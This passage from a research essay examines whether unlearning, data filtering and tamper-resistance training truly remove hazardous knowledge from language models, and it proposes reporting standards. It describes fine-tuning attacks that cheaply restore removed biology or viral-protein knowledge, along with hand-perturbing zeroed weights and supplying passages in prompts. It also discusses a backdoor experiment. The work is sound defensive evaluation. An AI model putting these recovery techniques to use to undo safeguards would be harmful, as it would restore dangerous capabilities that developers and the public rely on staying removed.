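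Some of the chess results support this. Marosi and Antal built models from the lower blocks of one checkpoint and the upper blocks of another from the same training run. The amount of training these models needed to learn to answer checks was between the amounts the two original checkpoints needed. In the smaller models, it decreased steadily as more blocks came from the later checkpoint. A model's readiness to learn the skill therefore seems to be spread over many layers. But these models had never been taught the skill, so the result doesn't show where a taught skill is stored.

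Distillation gives a different kind of evidence. In a cheaper version of their method, Lee, Foote and colleagues started the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of from random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower, roughly in proportion for Korean. This gradual slowing could mean that the skill was spread through the whole network, but a skill stored in a single layer could also fade gradually, because the formula damages every weight matrix to the same degree. Damaging one group of layers at a time would be a better test. If damaging one group slowed relearning to the speed of a never-taught model, and equal damage elsewhere did not, that group probably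 contained the information that made relearning fast.

Training can also keep a skill largely in one place, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology. Entanglement is therefore not inevitable, though it may be usual when nothing in training discourages it.

The chess experiments suggest a middle position. Much of what a model needs to respond to a check is general chess ability, which other skills also use, while the part specific to the skill can be very small. Deleting that part could remove the skill but leave most of what it depends on intact. The model could then relearn the skill quickly even if it had no other copy of the deleted part.

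## Hazardous knowledge in models whose weights are public

A company that keeps a model's weights private controls who can retrain it. Li and colleagues relied on that control when they left fine-tuning out of the threats they considered for WMDP. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. The risk then depends on how hard it is to restore the hazardous knowledge, whether or not that knowledge was confined to one region of the model.

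### Why localization doesn't settle the cost

Recovering removed knowledge takes computing power, suitable training data and some expertise. An attacker can pick the cheapest method that works, so the recovery cost is

$$C = \min_a \big[\, C_{\text{compute}}(a) + C_{\text{data}}(a) + C_{\text{expertise}}(a) \,\big],$$

where $a$ ranges over all such methods. The cost has a practical ceiling. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that no attacker will spend a large share of the compute that went into pretraining, because anyone who could do that could train a model without safeguards.

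A claim about where a model stores knowledge can be correct even if deleting those weights gives no protection. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model came close to such a case. After they deleted the weights reserved for biology, the model had almost no head start over one that had never been taught the subject, but it still caught up after about 184 million tokens of mixed text. That training takes about 0.28 exaFLOPs (2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations), by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. It would run in roughly a quarter of an hour on one high-end chip and cost about a dollar at $4 an hour.

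A localization claim can also be false while recovery looks impossible. Take the locker network again, with unit A set to zero, and suppose someone claims that A was the only place that stored Ada's number. Unit B holds the 7 too, so the claim is wrong. But this version has no unit C, and B's signal reaches the output only through two weights in a row, $u$ and $v$, which are both zero. The answer for Ada is $7uv$, the error is $e = 7 - 7uv$, and each training step of size η changes the two weights by

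$$\Delta u = 7\eta e v, \qquad \Delta v = 7\eta e u.$$

Both changes are zero, and B's own weight doesn't move either, so no amount of training on Ada's number will bring it back. But this only stops people who try nothing except ordinary training. If someone first sets $u$ and $v$ to 0.01 by hand, training with the earlier step size of 0.01 restores the number to within 5 percent in 14 steps, compared with 299 for a network that had never learned it.

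### Filtering out text on biological threats

If a region was the only store of some knowledge, deleting it leaves, at best, a model equivalent to one that was never taught that knowledge. The most protection that removal alone can give is therefore about the amount of training needed to teach the knowledge to such a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much training this takes for knowledge related to biological threats.

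They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To filter the text, they searched every document for keywords from a list. Their strong filter dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. A weaker version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which let some back in. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

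O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, far above chance. They discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

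For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, which trains the model to change the direction of its activations on hazardous text. Before any further training, this worked about as well as filtering. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles then quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if the filtered models had no hazardous knowledge to recover.

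O'Brien and colleagues ran a harder test by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

That is a large advantage over the alternatives, but the 305 million tokens are only 0.055 percent of the 550 billion used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50, while the essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts it at about $200. The difference may depend on whether the machine time O'Brien and colleagues reported covers one run or all four.

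Maiwald and colleagues describe 305 million tokens as the amount of training needed to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe it as an amount that the models withstood. If the models were still resistant when the test ended, the experiment didn't measure how much training recovery takes.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the bottleneck. Building the WMDP questions and training text cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert time, on good material. This is plausible for knowledge that is hard to find. But nobody knows how the quality of the material affects recovery, and an estimate based on what researchers paid to write a benchmark is a rough guide to what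 an attacker would have to spend.

Filtering can also be circumvented without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. The researchers point out that someone who can already find the right passage may not gain much from the model. That is true for a single fact, but less clearly true for a task that requires combining many facts.

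### What a fixed attack budget can establish

When an attack recovers the removed knowledge, the amount of training it used is an upper limit on how much is needed. A failed attack shows only that one method, with one set of data, needs more training than the testers used. Tests with a fixed amount of training are therefore useful for comparing defences, as when filtering outlasted circuit breaking, but they can't show that a model is safe to release.

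Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on about 315 billion tokens each, either including or leaving out viral proteins and their close relatives. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing families until they fully matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the cost of this fine-tuning for one broad group of viral proteins, with dollar figures based on $4 per chip-hour.

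| Model size | Compute for full recovery (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 | $1 |
| 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion weights | 14–24 | $47–79 |

These models had never been trained on viral proteins, so no removal method could have left less knowledge of them behind. Still, restoring the largest model cost under $80. That figure excludes the cost of finding data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. Recovery also extended beyond the prediction score. After Maiwald and colleagues further trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-weight models on laboratory measurements of mutations, the two models' correlation scores on viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

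A test with a training budget like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would have missed this recovery. For the protein models, 0.055 percent of pretraining is about 175 million tokens. The model with 650 million weights needed more than a billion to recover fully, so the test would have stopped about a sixth of the way through. Testers might have reported that the model resisted retraining, although restoring it completely cost about $15. The result also depends on which proteins they test. At the same model size, performance on another group of viral proteins recovered with 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, about a third of the compute listed in the table.

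Even training on permitted data can make a filtered model seem to recover. Further training on measurements from non-viral proteins alone closed 63 percent of the gap between the filtered model's score for viral mutations and the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. As in Deeb and Roger's experiments, recovery looks more complete when the comparison model hasn't had the same training.

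It is unclear how relearning will change as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to regain medical knowledge, whether the developer had filtered the data or used RMU, and that this share fell faster with RMU. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger filtered protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens.

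Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so a shrinking share can still be a growing number of tokens, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount. Their evidence for a rising share is weaker for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights and uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the one with 650 million. Dividing its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, a range that includes the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6. The extra compute may therefore come entirely from running a bigger model rather than from more data.

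A filter can also seem more effective as models improve while becoming easier to undo. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Yet Marosi and Antal report that in the same experiments, fine-tuning closed the gap with less than 0.2 percent of the pretraining tokens. Marosi and Antal's own chess models showed the same pattern. An amount of fine-tuning that is too small to restore the knowledge in one model may therefore be enough in the next, even with the same filter.

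### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the recovery cost of a model that had already learned the hazardous material. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first suppresses the knowledge and then rehearses attacks. In each round it simulates short fine-tuning attacks, checks how well they worked, and adjusts the weights from which the attacks started so that similar ones will work less well. With θ for those weights, it minimizes

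$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is small when the model still fails on hazardous text after an attack, and the second is small when the model still works normally on everything else. The two λs set how much each term counts.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When it rewarded a high prediction error after the attack, the model learned to make the error rise sharply over the first few steps, after which the simulated attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions, by contrast, hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack. The failed version shows that a relearning test can mislead if it stops too early, because after those first few steps the model seemed to have nothing left to recover.

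Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, average accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 35.2 percent with TAR, 64.9 percent with RMU and 70.5 percent with no defence. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated exam subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent, and it protected less reliably against some attacks that differed from the simulated ones. The researchers thought future work could easily fix this.

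Later evaluations were less favourable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues used several case studies to argue that such defences are very hard to evaluate and can easily appear more durable than they are. They cautioned against relying on such defences too heavily. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against 11 attacks, six of which altered the model's weights or activations. They found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods. The table shows some of their results, with biology accuracy in percent and a conversation score out of 10.

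| Method | Biology before attack | Biology after strongest tampering | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 1.2 |

TAR kept biology accuracy lowest, but its models often had difficulty writing fluently, which multiple-choice tests mostly failed to detect. Che and colleagues' TAR model scored 54 percent on MMLU, close to the 54.7 percent Tamirisa and colleagues had measured on most MMLU subjects, but its conversation score had collapsed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both re-evaluations found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own comparison partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run.

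General damage can't fully explain TAR's low score after tampering. Gradient difference left a model just as incoherent, yet its biology accuracy still rose to 67 percent after tampering. So TAR probably did obstruct retraining, as it was designed to. As Deeb and Roger warned, slow relearning in such a model is not evidence that the information is gone.

For a decision about release, obstruction would be as good as removal if it withstood every attack that people could afford to run. Tests by a defence's own developers have been a poor guide to whether it does. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. Studies also differ in their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.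 *TamperBench* provides a common set of tests and reports results for 21 models under nine kinds of tampering.

### What developers and official bodies ask for

Before releasing a model's weights, some developers now fine-tune it themselves to see how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was less capable than OpenAI o3, a private model that was itself below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. The researchers concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially ...". These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

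The company Thinking Machines followed a similar approach with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports the company's internal tests, tests by four outside organizations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities. The main question was whether release would add "material incremental risk beyond what existing open-weights models already pose", which the company concluded was unlikely. The company describes removing dangerous knowledge by data filtering or later training as an active research question, not an established solution.

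Both companies justify release by comparing the strongest version they could produce with other models. Neither sets a minimum for how hard the hazardous knowledge must be to recover. The comparison makes sense because filtering or unlearning this knowledge in one model achieves little if an attacker can download another that already has it. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. In *Can open weight models ever be safe*, the think tank CFG objects that this kind of judgment relies on a changing baseline, follows a company's internal framework and has no outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

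Fine-tuning tests were not standard practice before OpenAI's study. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering attacks. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously evaluated their models with the safeguards removed.

Official advice is consistent with the newer company practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to the weights, including tests of worst-case capability after adversarial fine-tuning, because testing only inputs and outputs can't reveal what a modified model could do. It doesn't say how expensive recovery should be. Some of the institute's researchers also worked on the protein-model study, which examined filtering directly. According to the institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological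 models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. That justification is weak for protein models of the sizes tested when the missing data are public, because recovery cost less than $80.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed practice in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and international forums, and found "no commonly adopted standards" for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. These jurisdictions therefore had no common recovery threshold either, although an individual law or code could still contain one.

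Developers may have legal duties even without a numerical threshold. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that existing tort law already requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer could be liable if malicious users can easily adapt its model to cause critical harm. If courts accept that argument, and a developer's own test shows that a little fine-tuning restores the removed knowledge, the test result could become evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

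## What a claim of necessity should report about recovery

Relearning experiments can test whether a region was the only place a skill was stored and whether it is irreplaceable, but not whether the model needed the region when using the skill. What they show depends on what researchers removed, what they retrained the model on, and whether the region could recover. The main experiments differ on all three.

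| Experiment | Removed | Relearning data | Baseline | Could the region regrow? | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Half the neurons, ranked by link to place names | The task's training set, including place names | Random pruning, in DistilGPT2 only; no never-taught model | Unclear | Irreplaceability, if the neurons stayed at zero |
| Deeb and Roger, split layers | Birthdays, by editing only later layers | Other birthdays | Never-taught model | Yes | Sole storage: false for the edited layers |
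| Doshi and Stickland | Hazardous biology, by unlearning | General web pages | None | No region chosen | None |
| Yoon and colleagues | Invented authors' names, by unlearning | Similar questions about other authors | Never-taught model | No region chosen | None |
| Guo, Syed and colleagues | Athletes' sports, by editing chosen parts | Other athletes' sports | Edits to other parts | Yes | Sole storage, weakly |
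| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, by deleting reserved weights | Biology and other text | Models trained on filtered text | No | Sole storage: supported. Irreplaceability: false |
| Marosi and Antal | Nothing: they withheld feedback on replies to check from the start | Games with that feedback restored | Untrained models of the same size | No region chosen | None |

When researchers removed knowledge without choosing a region, the results can show that information survived, but not where it was stored. Only Shilov and colleagues used a never-taught baseline and prevented the deleted region from regrowing, but they had deliberately confined the biology knowledge to that region. No experiment in the table deleted a region that ordinary training had produced, clearly kept it at zero during relearning, and also compared the result with a never-taught model.

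### Ablation can mislead even without retraining

A model can compensate for a missing part within a single prediction, without any change to its weights. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as an athlete's sport. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the word the model would otherwise have chosen.

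In the examples, after one layer was replaced, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading word's score, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was near the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. A layer that had contributed 10 points would then seem to contribute only 3.

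If the model still gives the right answer without a layer, it did not need that layer to use the skill. The layer may still have contributed in the intact model. When two layers cover for each other, the skill can survive the deletion of either one, even if deleting both destroys it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of the compensation for a deleted part comes from parts that were already opposing it. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for "true" and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the first neuron adds, so the intact score is 5. Deleting the first neuron removes its 10 but also the later neuron's −5, so the score falls by only 5, even though no spare part has switched on to replace the deleted neuron.

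Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they weakened and reversed it by degrees, and measured how a later part $r$ responded. Its contribution to the verdict followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

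where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the part opposes the signal. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had selected parts whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions needn't hold for the rest of a model.

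The type of ablation also matters in the equation, because setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average value can correspond to different values of λ and so produce different losses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found evidence for both kinds of compensation. Some attention heads responded when they stopped receiving the signal they normally suppress, while backup heads responded only when the researchers removed the original heads entirely.

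A skill may also depend on more parts than the obvious ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. Removing the five clearest induction heads from each model eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the model's benefit from repetition.

Similar problems affect another common test. Researchers train a probe to read some quantity from a model's activations, delete the single direction the probe uses, and see whether performance falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this does not test necessity, because the deletion usually leaves the quantity in the activations. For example, if the activations are $(y, y)$ and the probe reads the first copy of $y$, deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ just as well from the second.

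In small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, probes trained after one direction was deleted were nearly always as accurate as the original ones. Jiang therefore kept deleting directions and training new probes until their accuracy fell to chance or 100 directions had been deleted. On the odd-even task and another that combined permutations, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9 percent. Deleting the larger set reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4 percent for random sets of the same size.

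This is a much better test, but it covers only what a linear probe can detect. In one run, deleting 23 directions brought the probe down to chance, but the model still solved the task. The comparison with random sets is also essential, because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 also did serious damage on a task that involved counting nested brackets.

The converse mistake is to call a part necessary because restoring its activity restores the behaviour. In the locker network with A deleted, setting unit C's output to 7 by hand would bring back Ada's number, although C never stored it. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models that failed to apply two learned skills at once. Transplanting internal states from successful runs raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. But in a separate test, fixing selected internal signals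 at their average values changed the outcome in none of 32 cases.

### Fast recovery as a likelihood ratio

Fast recovery is evidence that copies of a skill remained only to the extent that it would be less likely without them. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{fast recovery} \mid \text{copies remained})}{P(\text{fast recovery} \mid \text{skill was localized and deleted})}.$$

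A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. The answer depends heavily on how easy the skill is to learn. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. They assume that the skill is equally likely to be easy or hard and that the deleted region stays at zero throughout.

| Assumed probability | Easy skill | Hard skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fast recovery if copies remained | 0.95 | 0.85 |
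| Fast recovery if the skill was localized and deleted | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fast learning by a never-taught model | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Without a never-taught baseline, we have to average over the two kinds of skill:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{0.5(0.95) + 0.5(0.85)}{0.5(0.95) + 0.5(0.05)} = \frac{0.90}{0.50} = 1.8.$$

If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that copies remained rises only from 50 to 64 percent.

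Now suppose a never-taught model gets the same training and learns slowly. For a skill of given difficulty, assume that its result doesn't depend on what happened in the other model. The ratio for the two results together is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{0.5(0.95)(0.05) + 0.5(0.85)(0.95)}{0.5(0.95)(0.05) + 0.5(0.05)(0.95)} = \frac{0.4275}{0.0475} = 9.$$

The probability that copies remained is now 90 percent. If the never-taught baseline model had also learned quickly, the same fast recovery would have given a ratio of only 1.04 and a probability of 51 percent.

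In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger. Editing the last layer largely stopped the attack. One training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images then brought the attack's success rate back to 97, 100 and 76 percent for three kinds of trigger. A classifier that had never had the backdoor stayed at 1 to 2 percent after the same step, so the step could not have taught the rule from scratch.

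Under the assumptions above, and without a baseline, slow recovery favours deletion by 5 to 1. But if the removal method obstructs training enough that slow recovery has a probability of 0.5 even when copies of the skill remain, the ratio is 1 and slow recovery is not evidence for deletion or against it.

### A sequence of tests

No single test can exclude every explanation of a skill's return. The table lists six, in an order that starts with the cheapest.

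| Test | Explanation it can exclude | Already carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the region and random regions of equal size | Any loss of that size does the same damage | Yes, including by Lo and colleagues in one model |
| Relearn with the region held at zero | The skill grew back in the region | In part: Shilov and colleagues did so for a region they had built |
| Hold out some targets, or shuffle them | The data taught the answers, or the model learns any rule this fast | Yes: Deeb and Roger held out facts, and Marosi and Antal shuffled rules for never-taught models |
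| Give a never-taught model the same relearning | The model rebuilt the skill from general ability | Yes, mostly in small models or for narrow skills |
| Record the full cost curve | The result depends on one threshold or training budget | In part: several studies report curves, but few cover a wide range of settings |
| Ablate again after relearning | The skill still depends on the old region, or the new location is wrong | A proposal: Lo and colleagues only ranked the neurons again |

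Running all six on the same region of an ordinary language model is also a proposal.

A random region used for comparison should match the original region in depth as well as size. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identified a group of 443 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose removal destroyed 97.1 percent of the benefit from repetition. Removing 443 of the other heads destroyed only 2.9 percent, but removing a random group with the same number of heads in each layer as the original destroyed 90.5 percent. That random group shared 222 heads with the original, because the original included more than half the heads in 17 layers. A region that large leaves too little of the model for a clean comparison.

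The simplest way to hold the region at zero is to multiply its output by zero throughout relearning, which also blocks the error signal that would change its weights. If the skill still recovers much faster than the baseline with the region held at zero, that is evidence against the claim that the skill was stored only there. Recovery at the baseline's speed is evidence only against the claim that the region is irreplaceable.

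Facts are easier to hold out of retraining than skills, but some skills can be split into parts. Marosi and Antal took a chess model trained only on games without checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 on other knight checks, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Since training on knight checks did not teach the model to block, someone could delete a region for answering checks, retrain on knight checks alone and test whether blocking returns.

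The test questions should also use new wording. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, methods such as gradient ascent and NPO suppressed only the phrasings used in unlearning. When tested with other phrasings, 77 to 87 percent of the models these methods produced still had the facts.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked whether comparing a model with one that was never taught the facts works when the answer is known. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then froze the lower layers and made the upper ones suppress the cities of 48 people. The facts were certainly still in the lower layers, but on ordinary questions these models were almost indistinguishable from models that had never learned them.

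Kaleem then retrained each model on half of the 48 people and tested it on the rest. He rated each diagnostic by how often a person chosen from the altered model scored higher than one from the never-taught model, so 0.5 means no difference. Relearning achieved between 0.65 and 0.80, while ordinary questions achieved at most 0.58. Probes also detected the hidden facts.

But the two tests gave different results for models after ordinary unlearning. After RMU, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, while relearning scored 0.82, so a probe at chance is not good evidence of removal. The relearning results for NPO were weaker, at 0.58 to 0.69, and Kaleem ran relearning on only one never-taught model, so some of that difference could be chance variation.

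Once the skill returns, researchers can look for the region that now supports it and delete that region, comparing the effect with deleting random regions, as before. If the original region could change during retraining, they should delete it again too. A collapse in the skill would show what the retrained model depends on, but not where the information was before relearning.

### What to put on the cost curve

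A recovery curve should plot performance against the amount of training for both the altered model and the baseline. Training steps are a poor unit because the number needed depends heavily on batch size (the amount of data in each step). When Marosi and Antal cut the batch size to a quarter, models that had never been taught the skill needed 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens.

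A single number for the whole curve can also mislead. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the remaining error over the course of relearning:

$$\text{RCD}^K = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^*\big].$$

Here $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error on the forgotten data after $t$ steps and $\Phi^*$ is the lowest error that training can reach. They treat a larger total as a sign of better unlearning. The measure uses more of the curve than a single threshold does, but a high starting error also raises the total.

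Suppose an unlearned model starts with an error 20 units above the minimum and halves that excess at every step, while a never-taught model starts 3 units above and reduces its excess by 10 percent per step. Summed over a long run, the excess errors are about 40 and 30. The unlearned model therefore appears slower to recover by this measure, although its excess error drops below 0.5 after 6 steps and the never-taught model's takes 18.

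Unlearning often leaves a model with a high error at the start of relearning. In Kaleem's GPT-2 models, NPO lowered the log-probability of the forgotten cities to 24 and 27 nats below the never-taught level. Reporting both recovery curves with their starting points would expose this problem.

The opposite problem arises when forgetting is incomplete and the altered model starts relearning with an advantage. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) estimates how much faster facts would return if no measurable advantage remained before relearning. The estimate was positive in every fit, so the starting advantage did not fully explain the faster relearning. But the estimate may involve extrapolation, because few facts may actually start without an advantage.

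The model also has to remain usable. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one unlearned classifier recovered the forgotten material within 4 to 5 epochs but scored zero on everything it was supposed to retain. *Source-Free Class Relearning* combines both results in one score,

$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f},$$

where $R_f$ is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class and $R_r$ is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the others. After an attack on classifiers unlearned with a method called Bad Teacher, average accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 1 to 96 percent. Applying the formula to the average accuracies gives 0.95. Classifiers that had never learned the class reach 0.49 under the same attack, so only the excess of 0.46 is evidence that something survived.

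### Objections to these standards

Training a never-taught baseline may take too much compute for a large model, but researchers can test a localization method on small models first. Kaleem's baselines needed only a few epochs of fine-tuning, and he trained the GPT-2 models on an ordinary processor. Facts learned through fine-tuning may be easier to remove than pretrained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on pretrained facts.

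Small models may also help predict what a larger baseline would do. Marosi and Antal used models with 60 million to 1 billion weights to predict how far withholding six skills would delay learning them in a model with 7 billion. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.058 nats of background loss. They studied withheld skills, but the same approach could be tried for relearning after a deletion.

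Measurements that take less compute than relearning can help researchers decide which models to test. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes J-Access, a score for how accessible forgotten knowledge still is before relearning. Models with higher scores tended to recover more, but the score did not predict which facts would return, so it can't replace a relearning test for a particular fact.

Another objection is that retraining from scratch doesn't define a unique reference. Different random seeds produce different models, and different ways of filtering the data can change the baseline even more. Researchers can therefore use the range of results from several retrained models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained five classifiers without the digit 3 and compared 14 unlearning methods with the range of their results. None of the approximate methods fell within the range on every probe.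 A recovery time well outside such a range is informative even though no single model is the correct reference. If the conclusion changes with the type of filtering, researchers should report that instead of choosing one baseline.

Relearning speed also depends on the learning rate and the data, so it isn't a fixed property of a model. That is a reason to give both models the same data and range of settings, and to report the best result for each. Using only settings that suit one model would bias the comparison. If the unlearned model recovers faster under nearly all settings, its advantage is hard to attribute to tuning. The evidence is weak if the faster model changes with the settings.

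A claim of necessity in use, meaning that the intact model relies on the region to perform the skill, needs careful ablations with random controls but no relearning test. A paper that makes only this claim should not describe the skill as "stored in" the region or "removed" by deleting it. Those descriptions are about what remains in the weights, which output tests can't determine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model, another can give exactly the same outputs while a hidden layer still contains everything the original had learned.

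Output tests can still show that unlearning has not reproduced a model that was never taught the facts. Every unlearned model that Kaleem tested gave the forgotten answers a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. But passing an output test doesn't prove that the information is gone.

### Stricter reporting for hazardous knowledge

When a localization claim supports a decision about hazardous knowledge, researchers should assume that the knowledge is recoverable until they have tried hard to recover it. One failed attempt is weak evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that surviving and deleted knowledge are equally likely and that an attack misses surviving knowledge 30 percent of the time. If deleted knowledge never returns in the test, the chance that the knowledge survived after one failed attack is

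$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 23\%.$$

A second failed attack lowers this to about 8 percent, but only if the two attacks fail for unrelated reasons. Repeating nearly the same fine-tuning run with another seed would lower it much less.

The attackers who try to recover the knowledge should include people who did not design the defence, and they should be free to try more than retraining. They might restore weights from an earlier version, move inactive weights slightly away from zero or put relevant passages in the prompt. The report should state the fewest resources, including data and expertise, that an attack needed to succeed, rather than an average over attacks. If no attack succeeded, it should state the most resources the attackers used and say that the knowledge was "not recovered" instead of "removed".

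Training should continue at least until a baseline model that was never taught the hazardous material has learned it, or until training costs more than the developer expects any attacker to spend. Developers can first run the full sequence of tests on a harmless subject of similar difficulty, then repeat the essential parts on the hazardous one under tighter security.

Publishing every detail would be risky, because a full account of the easiest successful attack would help others repeat it. Developers could publish the types of attack, the baselines, and curves showing how much knowledge returns with different amounts of data and compute, and share the exact training data and settings only with trusted evaluators. Those evaluators should be able to rerun the attack on the weights the developer plans to release, because fine-tuning after the original test may have changed how easily the knowledge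 returns.
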